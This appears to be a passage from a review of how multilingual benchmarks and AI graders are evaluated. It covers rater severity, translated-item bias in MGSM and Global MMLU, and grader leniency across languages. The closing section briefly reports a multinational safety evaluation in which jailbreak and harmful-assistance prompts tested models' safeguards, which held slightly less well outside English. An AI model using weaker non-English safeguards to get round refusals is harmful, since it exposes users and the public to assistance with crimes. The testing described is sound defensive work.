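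With a link for the grading and one for the items, the evaluator can estimate the model's weakness by subtracting both effects from the gap, which leaves 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. This estimate combines the uncertainty in all three numbers. If the standard errors are 0.05 for the gap and 0.10 for each link, and the errors are independent, the estimate has a standard error of 0.15. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so even with two good links the evaluator might not be able to tell whether the model is weaker in Swahili.

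### Rater models in AI evaluation

Four studies from 2026 apply these models to AI evaluation. Only one covers two languages, and its design does not isolate the effect of language.

Sunkavalli (2026) registered the analysis plan for that study, *LLM Judges as Raters*, before collecting the data. Twelve AI graders from four companies scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English student essays. Each grader scored every essay three times. On the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human reference scores on average, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The usual check, correlation with the human scores, would have missed this 219-point difference, because all twelve graders had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56.

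About 57% of the variance in the Portuguese scores came from differences between essays on the same topic, 17% from the graders' general severity, 14% from graders disagreeing about particular essays, and 8% from repeated runs of the same grader. Averaging more runs reduces only that last 8%. Severity also changed between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5, so an evaluator who upgraded the grader between the English and Swahili runs could accidentally create a large gap between the languages.

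The English essays show that AI graders can share a bias. All eleven gave lower scores than the trained human raters on all four sets of essays. Comparing the AI graders only with each other would have shown which were strictest, but not that they were all stricter than the human raters.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found a bias that AI graders shared and that depended on the content. They had nine AI models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, and anchored the comments and questions to a scale based on ratings by 11,143 people. They then added a term for each combination of AI grader and the group a comment targeted, as one could do for each combination of grader and language. Of these 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale and their own general severity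 would predict. The human anchor revealed this shared effect, but it can't show whether the people or the models were closer to the truth.

The same study gives another reason not to rely on agreement. The AI graders agreed well on the question about violence, but their thresholds for its five answer options were out of order, which suggests they were not using the options as a proper scale. Reversing the order of the ten questions in the instructions also made four of the nine models significantly less willing to choose a more hateful rating. Translating the grading prompt could plausibly have effects of this size, but the study didn't compare languages, and the comments were largely in English.

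Correcting for severity doesn't make an AI grader interchangeable with a human one. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate many-facet models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 small open models. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. The paper also estimated how hard each summary was to judge on each criterion, based on how far its ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. These difficulty estimates had a correlation of only 0.15 between people and AI graders. When the analysis included only the three expert raters and the seven larger models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still only 0.09 for difficulty. The study didn't compare languages, but the result matters for studies that do, because people who check only the answers that seem hard to grade could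 miss many of the AI graders' mistakes.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalyzed 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems. After the researchers adjusted for the graders' severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked highest, above the summaries written by people.

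They had also tried to include the summary's source as a facet, but that model was not identified, so they fitted a separate model for each source. This makes the new ranking less certain, because separately fitted scales don't automatically have the same zero. This study also did not compare languages.

In Sunkavalli's data, the eleven AI graders that scored both sets of essays gave average scores about 9% of the scale below the human reference in Portuguese and 19% below it in English. This difference doesn't establish that AI graders are harsher in English, because the essays, the type of writing, the scoring guides and the source of the reference scores also differed. The Portuguese reference scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the English ones came from two trained raters per essay.

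To test how much one of these differences mattered, Sunkavalli had the eleven graders rescore some of the Portuguese essays with a single overall mark instead of five separate ones. The graders' shifts in severity ranged from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, compared with −0.84 to +0.42 between the Portuguese and English essays. Changing the scoring guide within one language can therefore shift severity about as much as switching between the two collections did. Isolating the effect of language would require the graders to score the same essays, with the same guide, in both languages.

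## How often do translated questions behave differently for language models?

Dhar and colleagues found significant DIF relative to English in 48.3% of the items they tested from MGSM, a grade-school mathematics benchmark, and in 31.8% of those from Global MMLU, a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions. For comparison, the study of Israel's university entrance test found DIF in 34% of the verbal items. The two benchmark rates are hard to take at face value, though, because they depend on how the researchers chose their anchors and scored the answers.

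### A hundred models as test-takers

Dhar and his co-workers tested 102 models on MGSM in 11 languages and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models were openly available and had fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so none was among the strongest. A standard software package marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers then fitted separate IRT models for each language and, in Global MMLU, for each of six subject areas.

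Kendall's W measures how closely the languages agree on which items are hard. W is 1 if every language ranks the items in the same order. Unrelated rankings would give about 0.09 with 11 languages and 0.14 with seven.

| Item parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, Rasch model | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Difficulty, two-parameter model | 0.53 | 0.42–0.64 |
| Discrimination, two-parameter model | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |

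Items that are hard in one language tend to be hard in others, but an item's discrimination in one language barely predicts its discrimination in another. When the researchers split the 100 models into two halves and estimated discrimination in each, the two sets of MGSM estimates had an average correlation of 0.61 within a language but only 0.10 between languages, so the small number of models doesn't fully explain the mismatch. Metric invariance requires equal discrimination, so even a comparison of how much a model *improved* in two languages may be unreliable on these benchmarks.

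To choose anchors for the DIF test, they ranked the items by difficulty in each language, calculated how much each item's rank varied across languages, and took the quarter whose ranks varied least. In MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. They used the anchors to put each language on the same scale as English, measured how far each remaining item had shifted, and set the significance threshold so that about 5% of the flagged items should be false alarms.

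The share of items with significant DIF ranged from 34% to 63% across the ten target languages of MGSM, with Swahili and Telugu highest. In Global MMLU, the share was 21% to 27% for five languages and 69% for Swahili. The average shift, ignoring its direction, was 1.14 logits in MGSM and 1.50 in Global MMLU. These shifts equal 2.7 and 3.5 on the ETS delta scale, where large DIF starts at 1.5.

Some of the reported shift is noise, because the average size of the shifts, ignoring direction, would be above zero even if no item had really shifted. With 100 models, chance alone would produce an average shift of roughly 0.2 logits for items that half the models get right, and 0.5 logits for items that 95% get right. Chance therefore doesn't explain most of the reported shift.

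### What the anchors and the scoring leave out

The anchors were the items whose difficulty ranks changed least, and the other items were then tested for changes in difficulty. Leaving the most stable items out of the count raises the DIF rate. If none of the anchors has DIF, the rate is about 36% for all of MGSM and about 24% for all of Global MMLU.

A stable rank also doesn't mean an item is equally hard in both languages, because a shift shared by all items would leave every rank unchanged. Dhar and his colleagues conclude that the instability is specific to certain items and not inherent to a language. But their analysis, like any DIF analysis, could not have detected a shift shared by all items in a language.

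The Rasch model used for the DIF test can also make a change in discrimination look like a change in difficulty. If an item's discrimination falls from 2 to 1 in translation, and most of the language models are about one logit above its difficulty, the item will appear about one logit harder.

Guessing could have a similar effect and may explain part of the Swahili result on Global MMLU. If a small model understands little Swahili and guesses among four options, it gets about a quarter of the items right, however hard they are. Items that are easy in English then look much harder in Swahili relative to the other items, and hard ones look easier, even if the translation is perfect.

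Dhar and colleagues also did not record why an answer was wrong. On MGSM, a model writes out its reasoning and software extracts the final number. If the software can't find the number, the answer is marked wrong. If this happens mainly on items with a certain kind of answer, those items look harder than they are. Dhar and colleagues do not discuss how often it happened.

DIF was most common in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (45.1% of tested items) and least common in the humanities (23.5%). Yet the difficulty ranks of science and medical questions agreed better across languages than those of other subjects. These findings can both be true if science items vary more in difficulty, because a one-logit shift then moves an item past fewer others. For explaining a score gap, the shifts matter more than the ranks.

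### How much of the MGSM gap disappeared after repairs

At least some of the DIF in MGSM probably comes from faults that Peter and colleagues had already found. Dhar and colleagues cite the original benchmark, not the corrected version. In one German item, "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" was translated as "each additional glass". If a full-price glass costs $5, four glasses cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that reads the German correctly is marked wrong.

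The table shows how the average gap across all ten target languages changed after the researchers corrected the items and replaced the script that extracts the answers.

| Model | English, before → after | Average of ten languages, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 92.2 → 99.5 | 5.4 → 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 92.2 → 99.2 | 5.4 → 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 93.3 → 99.1 | 5.5 → 0.5 |
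| GPT-5 Nano | 96.4 → 97.6 | 87.9 → 95.1 | 8.5 → 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.6 → 99.6 | 88.0 → 95.8 | 9.6 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.4 → 97.2 | 83.8 → 90.4 | 10.6 → 6.8 |

The three strongest models have almost no gap left, and none of them still scores best in English. But they now answer nearly every question correctly, so MGSM leaves little room for a gap that harder questions might reveal. Gemma 3 12B, the closest in size to the models in the DIF study, kept almost two-thirds of its gap.

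Faulty answer extraction is a grading error, but it can look like DIF. The old script misread numbers such as "2.000", so mainly items with answers in the thousands would have looked harder in French. For GPT-5, the new script alone raised the score in French and also in Spanish, where the gain was 3.6 points, but it changed nothing in German, Japanese or Chinese. All of GPT-5's 8.8-point gain in Japanese came from the corrected items.

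### Counting the translation errors

Researchers can also look for translation errors and then check how they affected scores, instead of looking for unusual scores. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) did this with machine translations of five English benchmarks into European Union languages. The Danish translation of a science question changed a shorter stopping distance to a shorter stopping time. The Slovenian translation of an arithmetic problem changed feet to meters, which spoiled the calculation.

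The researchers had AI models mark translation errors, then compared accuracy on items with and without them. They controlled for whether a model had solved the English original and for oddities in the English text. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on items with a translation error, or 6 to 11 points lower among items that models had solved in English.

This effect is modest. If a third of the items contained an error that lowered their score by 7 points, the overall score would fall by just over 2 points. The true effect may be larger, because the AI models were not very good at finding errors. Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in 225 items in nine languages, and the best AI model's markings matched theirs with an F1 score of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect. Items with missed errors are counted as error-free, which lowers that group's average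 score and shrinks the measured difference.

Removing the estimated effect of the errors changed the models' scores but hardly changed their ranking. The errors are therefore unlikely to change which model looks best in Danish, but they can affect estimates of how much worse a model is in Danish than in English, because those estimates depend on the scores themselves.

A third approach is to examine each failure and decide what caused it. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated a benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email and calendar apps. Seven models scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower in the ten target languages than in English. The researchers attributed 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to the grader.

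These shares depend on judgments about what counts as an agent's failure. Linguists who read the agents' logs found that some of the most consequential mistakes in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian came from missing articles and plural endings, which made agents do more than the user had asked. An English instruction to delete "the email" is clear, but in a language that doesn't mark plurals it could mean several emails. Caciolai and colleagues list such cases under agent failures. They could equally be described as items that became harder because they contained less information, and a DIF analysis would probably treat them that way.

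### Can translation make an item easier?

Questions translated from English often keep traces of English word order and phrasing. These traces might help a model trained mostly on English score better than it would on questions in natural Chinese. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, call this possible inflation the "Translation Tax" and tried to measure it in four ways, mostly on Chinese translations of MMLU.

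In a first test, three GPT models answered the original English items and the Chinese items translated back into English. If translation had removed English cues, scores should be lower on the back-translated items. They were lower by an average of 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). But one of the three models often gave no readable answer, and without it the drop was 1.5 points and no longer significant. Back-translation can also introduce ordinary errors, which would also lower scores.

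They then had an AI model rate how strongly 30 items showed traces of English. Of the 26 items with usable ratings, 25 had no score difference to explain, so the attempt was uninformative.

The third comparison was between the translated questions and questions from real Chinese exams. The GPT models scored about the same on both. Two Chinese models, deepseek-chat and qwen-max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated questions, while a third, glm-4.5, scored slightly higher on them. The two sets cover different material, so the Chinese models may be better at the material on Chinese exams.

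Finally, the researchers had an AI model rewrite 119 translated items in more natural Chinese without changing their content. This is the best of the four designs because only the wording changes. Across five models, scores rose by 2.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1. If traces of English had inflated the scores, removing them should have lowered the scores.

Lin and colleagues emphasize that scores rose 10.3 points on items with a lot of English "residue" and fell 1.5 points on items with little. But they classed an item as high-residue if all three GPT models had solved it in English and at least one had failed it in Chinese. Scores on items chosen because a model failed them will tend to rise after almost any rewording. On the low-residue items, the same three models had been right in both languages, so their scores could only stay the same or fall. The way the items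 were selected therefore accounts for some of the difference, and perhaps all of it.

The audit also shows that a software bug can look like a difference between models. An early version of the prompts printed each option's letter twice in the rewritten items ("A. A."), and the results seemed to show that Western and Chinese models responded differently to natural wording. This difference disappeared after the researchers fixed the bug. The fix also revealed that glm-4.5 had relied on the doubled letters, because without them it gave a readable answer only 34% of the time.

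In the same sample of 228 items, the researchers found two history items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions. They noticed because the answer keys didn't match. On a four-option test, about a quarter of such mix-ups would have the same key by chance, so comparing keys would miss them.

### Questions that depend on American or European knowledge

Even an accurately translated question can require knowledge that few people outside the United States have. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) had 200 people review 2,850 English questions, 50 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three people judged each question. By majority vote, the reviewers judged that 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect.

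Of these questions, 86.5% of those tagged with a single culture concerned Western culture, and 84.9% of those tagged with a single region concerned North America or Europe. Culture-bound questions made up 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

This is almost the reverse of the DIF results, where the humanities had the lowest rate. The two findings are compatible because they concern different problems. A question about the US Supreme Court requires American knowledge whether it is asked in English or Swahili. If a model knows the answer equally well in both languages, the item has no DIF, even though it may be unsuitable for testing a model meant for Tanzania. Removing only the items with DIF will therefore leave most such questions in the test.

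The kind of question also affected the ranking of models. When Singh and colleagues used only the culture-bound questions, an average of 5.7 models per language changed rank compared with the ranking on all the reviewed questions. When they used only the neutral ones, the average was 3.4. Part of this difference arises because the neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them would resemble the full ranking.

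Reviewers also edited 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked. Many of those edits may have only made a sentence more fluent, so the share of samples with translation errors may be lower.

### Separating language proficiency from cultural knowledge

A model may know more about Greek law in Greek than in English and still score lower in Greek, because it understands the language less well. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two effects using 79 models and 13 languages. Each model answered culture-neutral questions and questions about local culture, in English and in the local language.

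The researchers put all the results on one Rasch scale, where each question has a single difficulty and each model has a separate ability for each combination of question type and language. They then calculated three differences:

- GlobalGap: ability in the local language minus ability in English, on neutral questions. This is meant to measure proficiency.
- LocalGap: the same difference on cultural questions, which is meant to combine proficiency with access to cultural knowledge.
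- KnowledgeGap: LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

In Chinese, for example, the average GlobalGap was −0.44 logits and the average LocalGap was +0.48, so the KnowledgeGap was 0.92. Among the models in the main analysis, GlobalGap was not positive in any language, while KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of cases. The researchers conclude that local languages usually give models better access to local knowledge, but that the models' weaker proficiency in those languages often hides this advantage.

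The calculation assumes that there is no DIF, meaning that translation doesn't change an item's difficulty. The results of Dhar and his co-workers make this doubtful. The assumption is especially problematic here because the neutral questions were translated from English into the local language, and the cultural ones from the local language into English.

Suppose translation makes every item harder by c logits. The neutral items are c harder in the local language, which lowers GlobalGap by c. The cultural items are c harder in *English*, which raises LocalGap by c. KnowledgeGap is the difference between the two, so it is 2c too high. The average KnowledgeGap ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 logits across language resource levels. Values of c from 0.34 to 0.48 would fully account for these averages, even if the models had no better access to cultural knowledge in the local language.

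Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the English translations of the cultural questions and dropped those that were poor or merely acceptable. This should have removed serious mistakes, but reviewers can easily miss a shift of a third of a logit.

Comparisons between models are more reliable. Chinese-made models had an average KnowledgeGap of 1.44 logits in Chinese, against 0.74 for other models. All of them answered the same questions, so a translation effect that is equal for every model cancels out. The difference of 0.70 logits suggests that the Chinese-made models have a real advantage on these questions in Chinese, although some may have been trained on the exam questions.

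### From a flagged item to its cause

DIF in a benchmark shows that an item's difficulty, relative to the anchors, differs between two languages for the models in the sample. A mistranslation, a script that misreads the answer, or memorization can cause this. MGSM's English questions have been public for years, and Peter and his co-workers warn that models may have seen them during training. A memorized English item becomes easier in English and looks too hard in every other language, even if the translations are perfect.

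Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating unstable items or removing them. A new translation would help with the German glasses, but not with a memorized item or a misread number, so it makes sense to read the models' full answers first. An item that is too hard only in German may have a bad German translation, while one that is too hard in all ten target languages more likely has something unusual in its English version.

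An item can also be faulty without showing DIF. One German translation in MGSM had "Thursday" where the English had "Tuesday", but most models guessed what the question meant and solved it. In another item, the error was in the English original, which said that Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah, although the answer key was correct only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. A DIF analysis would not flag such a question if it were equally hard in every language.

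The reported rates also don't show whether DIF widened or narrowed the score gaps. Dhar and his colleagues give the average size of the shifts but not their direction, and shifts in opposite directions could largely cancel in the total score. To explain a gap, an evaluator needs the average shift with its sign.

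## Do AI graders score the same answer differently in different languages?

An AI grader that is too strict in Swahili widens the score gap with English, and one that is too lenient hides part of it. Researchers have given more than a dozen AI graders matching answers in several languages, and every grader's scores changed with the language. Graders asked for a general quality score tend to be more lenient in languages with less training text, but graders that check answers against detailed English criteria can be harsher on answers in other languages.

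### Higher scores in Hindi than in English

The best evidence on severity comes from *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* by Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026). They used RewardBench, a set of English instructions each paired with a better and a worse answer, and its translations into 22 other languages. Four prompted models (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B) scored every answer from 1 to 5. Four reward models (URM, BTRM and two versions of Skywork-Reward) scored the same answers on their own open-ended scales.

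The prompted graders' average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, although the answers were supposed to mean the same thing. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. The reward models showed a similar pattern, with English lowest. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of web pages was −0.81, so languages with less text online tended to get higher scores.

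The shift has large effects when a fixed cut-off decides which answers pass. When Zhou and colleagues set one cut-off for all languages at the median score, the share of answers that the reward models accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. One reward model scored an answer that went along with the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The English version got −4.51 and failed, while the Ukrainian version got 3.57 and passed. Using a separate cut-off for each language would depend on identifying the language correctly.

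An evaluator can't correct for this leniency by subtracting half a point from every Hindi score. The graders broadly agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest, but not on the size of the shifts. The correlation between two graders' language averages was 0.59 for two reward models built on Llama, and close to zero for some other pairs. The shift also varied from answer to answer. After the researchers centered the scores, 18.8% of the remaining variance came from particular answers scoring higher or lower in particular languages.

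It isn't clear how far the pattern extends. Hindi and Hebrew have less text online than French, but much more than Yoruba. The prompted graders also received their instructions in the language of the answer, so part of their shift may come from the translated instructions. This can't explain the reward models' shift, because they get no instructions.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that graders inflate scores when they are uncertain. They tested this by measuring how surprising each answer was to the language model underlying a reward model. Languages with more surprising text did get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. But within a single language, more surprising chat answers mostly got lower scores. Language also still helped predict the score after controlling for surprise, so uncertainty is at most part of the explanation.

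### Why pairwise tests miss the shift

Developers usually validate a grader by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it ranks the better of two answers higher. This can't reveal a shift in severity. If the grader adds the same amount c to every score in Hindi, and the two answers would otherwise score a and b, the difference between them is

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

Suppose a grader gives a good answer 3.6 and a bad one 2.9 in English, and gives their Hindi translations 4.1 and 3.4. It ranks the answers correctly in both languages. But with a pass mark of 3.2, the bad answer fails in English and passes in Hindi.

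This happened in the RewardBench experiment, where pairwise accuracy was generally above 90%. Even where it was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points between languages. The same cancellation makes it fairly safe to compare two models within Hindi, but not to compare a Hindi score with an English one.

A grader can also become less accurate in another language, or make different mistakes. Suppose it judges 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, first in English and then in Swahili translation. These invented cases show how the three faults differ:

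| Grading | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score | Correct verdicts | Verdicts same as in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54 | 4 | 58 | 90 | – |
| Swahili, more lenient | 60 | 10 | 70 | 90 | 88 |
| Swahili, less accurate | 48 | 10 | 58 | 78 | 88 |
| Swahili, different mistakes | 54 | 4 | 58 | 90 | 80 |

The lenient grader raises the score by 12 points without making more mistakes than it did in English. The less accurate grader makes more than twice as many mistakes, but they cancel out and the score stays the same. Both change 12 verdicts, so an evaluator can't tell from the number of changed verdicts which fault the grader has. The grader in the last row changes the most verdicts, yet its score and accuracy are the same as in English.

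### How often verdicts change

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured this last kind of consistency. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B as graders on parallel versions of five datasets, covering 25 languages in total. The tasks were answering questions, solving math problems, translating, summarizing and continuing a dialogue. Every answer the models graded was the dataset's own reference answer, so an ideal grader would have accepted all of them.

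They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They reported an average of about 0.3, but the values they list average 0.24 when the graders labeled answers "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.17 when they gave one to five points. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, which have little training text. Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use, was on average more consistent than Llama 3.3 and GPT-3.5, but not more consistent than GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5.

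These figures make the graders look worse than they were, because kappa is hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In the question-answering test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reference answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, verdicts in two languages would match 95.4% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.14 means they matched about 96.1% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but it accepted only 66% of those, and its verdicts matched much less often, about 79% of the time.

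The study also could not have detected leniency toward bad answers, because it included no wrong answers. A grader that accepted everything would have looked perfect. Some of the inconsistency may come from the math problems, which were taken from MGSM, where some translated questions no longer match their answer keys. A grader that solved such a question correctly would be right to reject the reference answer.

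### Less accurate in Chinese, but no preference for English

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) tested pairwise grading with 419 pairs of answers from the LLMBar benchmark. In each pair, one answer objectively follows the instruction better, and most of the pairs are designed to mislead graders. Four graders compared every pair in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, with the answers shown in both orders.

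They also compared the correct English answer with its Chinese translation, where the right verdict is a tie. The last two columns of the table show how often each grader preferred one version.

| Grader | Correct, English pairs | Correct, Chinese pairs | Verdicts that changed | Preferred English version | Preferred Chinese version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
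| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.2% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

With the mixed-language pairs included, between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts differed from those in English. Some of these changes may have little to do with language. Graders are sensitive to small changes in wording, and Yin did not test how many verdicts would change if the English were rephrased.

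The loss of accuracy is more informative, because random changes in close cases would raise and lower accuracy about equally often. GPT-4.1 Mini got about 10% of the comparisons right in English and wrong in Chinese, but only about 4% the other way round. So either the graders understood the task better in English, or the Chinese translations made the better answer harder to recognize.

All four graders were most accurate in English, but when they did prefer one version of an answer to its translation, they chose the Chinese version more often. Zhou and colleagues also found that their graders were more generous outside English.

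### Is a translated answer equally good?

These comparisons assume that a translated answer is as good as the original. That assumption can be wrong even when the translator makes no mistakes. If the instruction is to write a sentence of exactly ten words, a correct English answer will often have more or fewer than ten when translated. A translator can also make a fluent answer clumsy, or correct a mistake that made the original answer bad.

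Yin told the translating model, GPT-4.1 Mini, to preserve every mistake. An automatic audit then flagged 19 of the 419 items. With those removed, the share of changed verdicts was still between 9.1% and 13.8%. But the audit only checked for missing text, large drops in length and changes in numbers, so it probably would not have flagged a mistake that the model had corrected.

Translation errors probably don't explain the RewardBench results. Translation should introduce more errors in languages with less training text, which would lower the scores in those languages, but the scores were higher. It is harder to rule out that translation fixed mistakes in the original answers. If it improved the worse answers, a fair grader would give them higher scores, and we would wrongly conclude that the grader was lenient.

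One way around the problem is to compare the AI grader's scores with people's scores for the same answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge...* (2026), a survey of how researchers use AI graders outside English, cites a 2024 study in which Rishav Hada and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed about an answer, most strongly in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin script. This tendency is in the same direction as the shift on RewardBench, and measuring it doesn't depend on whether translated answers are equally good.

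Another way is to damage answers on purpose. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) took ten reference answers in each of four languages and made worse versions, for instance by deleting sentences or changing numbers. The grader, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B, then had to pick the original. It was right 82% of the time in English, 84% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. When the two answers swapped places, its verdict stayed the same for 63% of the English pairs but only 48% of the Swahili ones.

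With ten answers per language, only the drop in Swahili is large enough to take seriously, and even that result needs to be repeated with more answers and a stronger grader. The method can measure a grader's accuracy without assuming that answers are equally good across languages, but because it compares answers in pairs, it can't measure whether the grader is harsher in some languages than in others.

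### The language of the scoring guide

An evaluator who grades Swahili answers has to decide whether to translate the scoring guide into Swahili. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested this and other changes to the prompt with four open models as graders (Gemma 3 27B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5) in 27 languages. Most of the answers were human-written references. Translating the instructions and the guide into the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma gave the same answers by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's by 0.32. The largest drop in any language was 2.16 points, in Yoruba.

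Gemma's increase may have little to do with language. With the plain English instructions, it gave reference answers an average of only 2.29 points, far below the other graders' averages. Its scores moved into the normal range under the other prompts too, so translating the guide may just have been one of several ways to fix a bad prompt. Still, the results show that an evaluator can't assume translating a guide will leave scores unchanged, or use its effect on one grader to predict its effect on another.

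In most of these tasks, scores depended less on the language of the answer than on the choice of grader. The grader accounted for 44% of the variance in scores for summaries and 25% for answers to questions, while language accounted for 3% and 1%. This is another reason to use the same grader in every language.

The language of the scoring guide probably matters more when the guide is very specific. HealthBench is a medical benchmark in which physicians wrote separate English criteria for each conversation. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Judging the Judges* that when a user wrote in Spanish, an English reply often scored higher than a Spanish one. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the average score of the Spanish replies. The checks were exploratory and the researchers give no figures, but they considered the problem serious enough to restrict their own evaluation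 to English.

The first observation alone is weak evidence of a grading problem, because models may give better medical advice in English. The second is stronger evidence, because the replies stayed the same and only the criteria changed. It would be stronger if the researchers had also reported how English replies scored under the Spanish criteria, since the translated guide might have raised those scores too.

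Hisada and colleagues (2025), in *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark*, found that GPT-4.1's accuracy score held up when it answered translated HealthBench questions in Japanese, but its scores for following instructions and for communication fell sharply. The grader often rejected appropriate Japanese answers because they didn't match the literal wording of the English criteria. In one case, it marked down an answer that suggested tofu and natto as protein sources for a patient with type 2 diabetes, even though the dietary advice seemed to fit Japanese guidelines.

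Translating the criteria would solve only part of this problem, because a translation keeps foreign assumptions about medical care. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan, therefore changes the criteria as well. A criterion that doesn't suit Japanese medicine is a fault in the item, just as an incomplete answer key is, though it looks like harsh grading.

These results are the opposite of those on RewardBench, possibly because a general instruction to rate quality lets an unsure grader be lenient. A detailed English checklist allows less leniency, and an answer in another language is more likely to differ from the expected wording. No study has tested both kinds of guide on the same multilingual answers, so this explanation is a guess.

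### Translating the answers into English first

An evaluator can also translate every answer into English and grade only the English text, as researchers did with the short student answers from TIMSS. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, used this method for longer answers from language models. They asked eleven models about 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a human right, each in eight languages. GPT-4.1 then scored the English text of each answer from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

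The models endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 had the widest range, from an average of 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. These differences could reflect the models' behavior or arise in translation, so the researchers checked the method by having Gemma 3 27B score answers both in the original language and in English translation.

For most languages the two sets of scores were similar. In Zulu, the translated answers looked more favorable to restricting rights, and more of the scores were at the extremes. Samway and colleagues suggest that translation lost some information. This is plausible, because their scenarios changed more when translated into Zulu and back into English than they did with any other language. The average similarity to the original English was 0.81 for Zulu and at least 0.92 for every other language.

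The Zulu grading could have been at fault instead. If Gemma read Zulu poorly, it might have missed strong statements and given too many scores near the middle. The English scores would then be more accurate. Finding out would require Zulu speakers to score the same answers. The check also used a different grader from the main study, so it doesn't show how GPT-4.1 would have scored the original Zulu.

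Translating answers first lets the grader work in its best language with one scoring guide. But it moves the problem to the translator, and if the translation makes a hedged answer sound definite, the grader can't detect the change.

### AI and human grading of safety answers

In 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union compared AI and human graders in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore's institute led. The participants translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, although some languages got only part of the set. The prompts tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, would help with crimes, reveal private information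 or violate intellectual property, and whether jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) would work on them.

A third model, unnamed in the report, judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then judged the same answers. According to the human verdicts, the safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Vij and colleagues conclude that the AI grader was promising as a baseline but needed human oversight, especially for answers with mixed signals.

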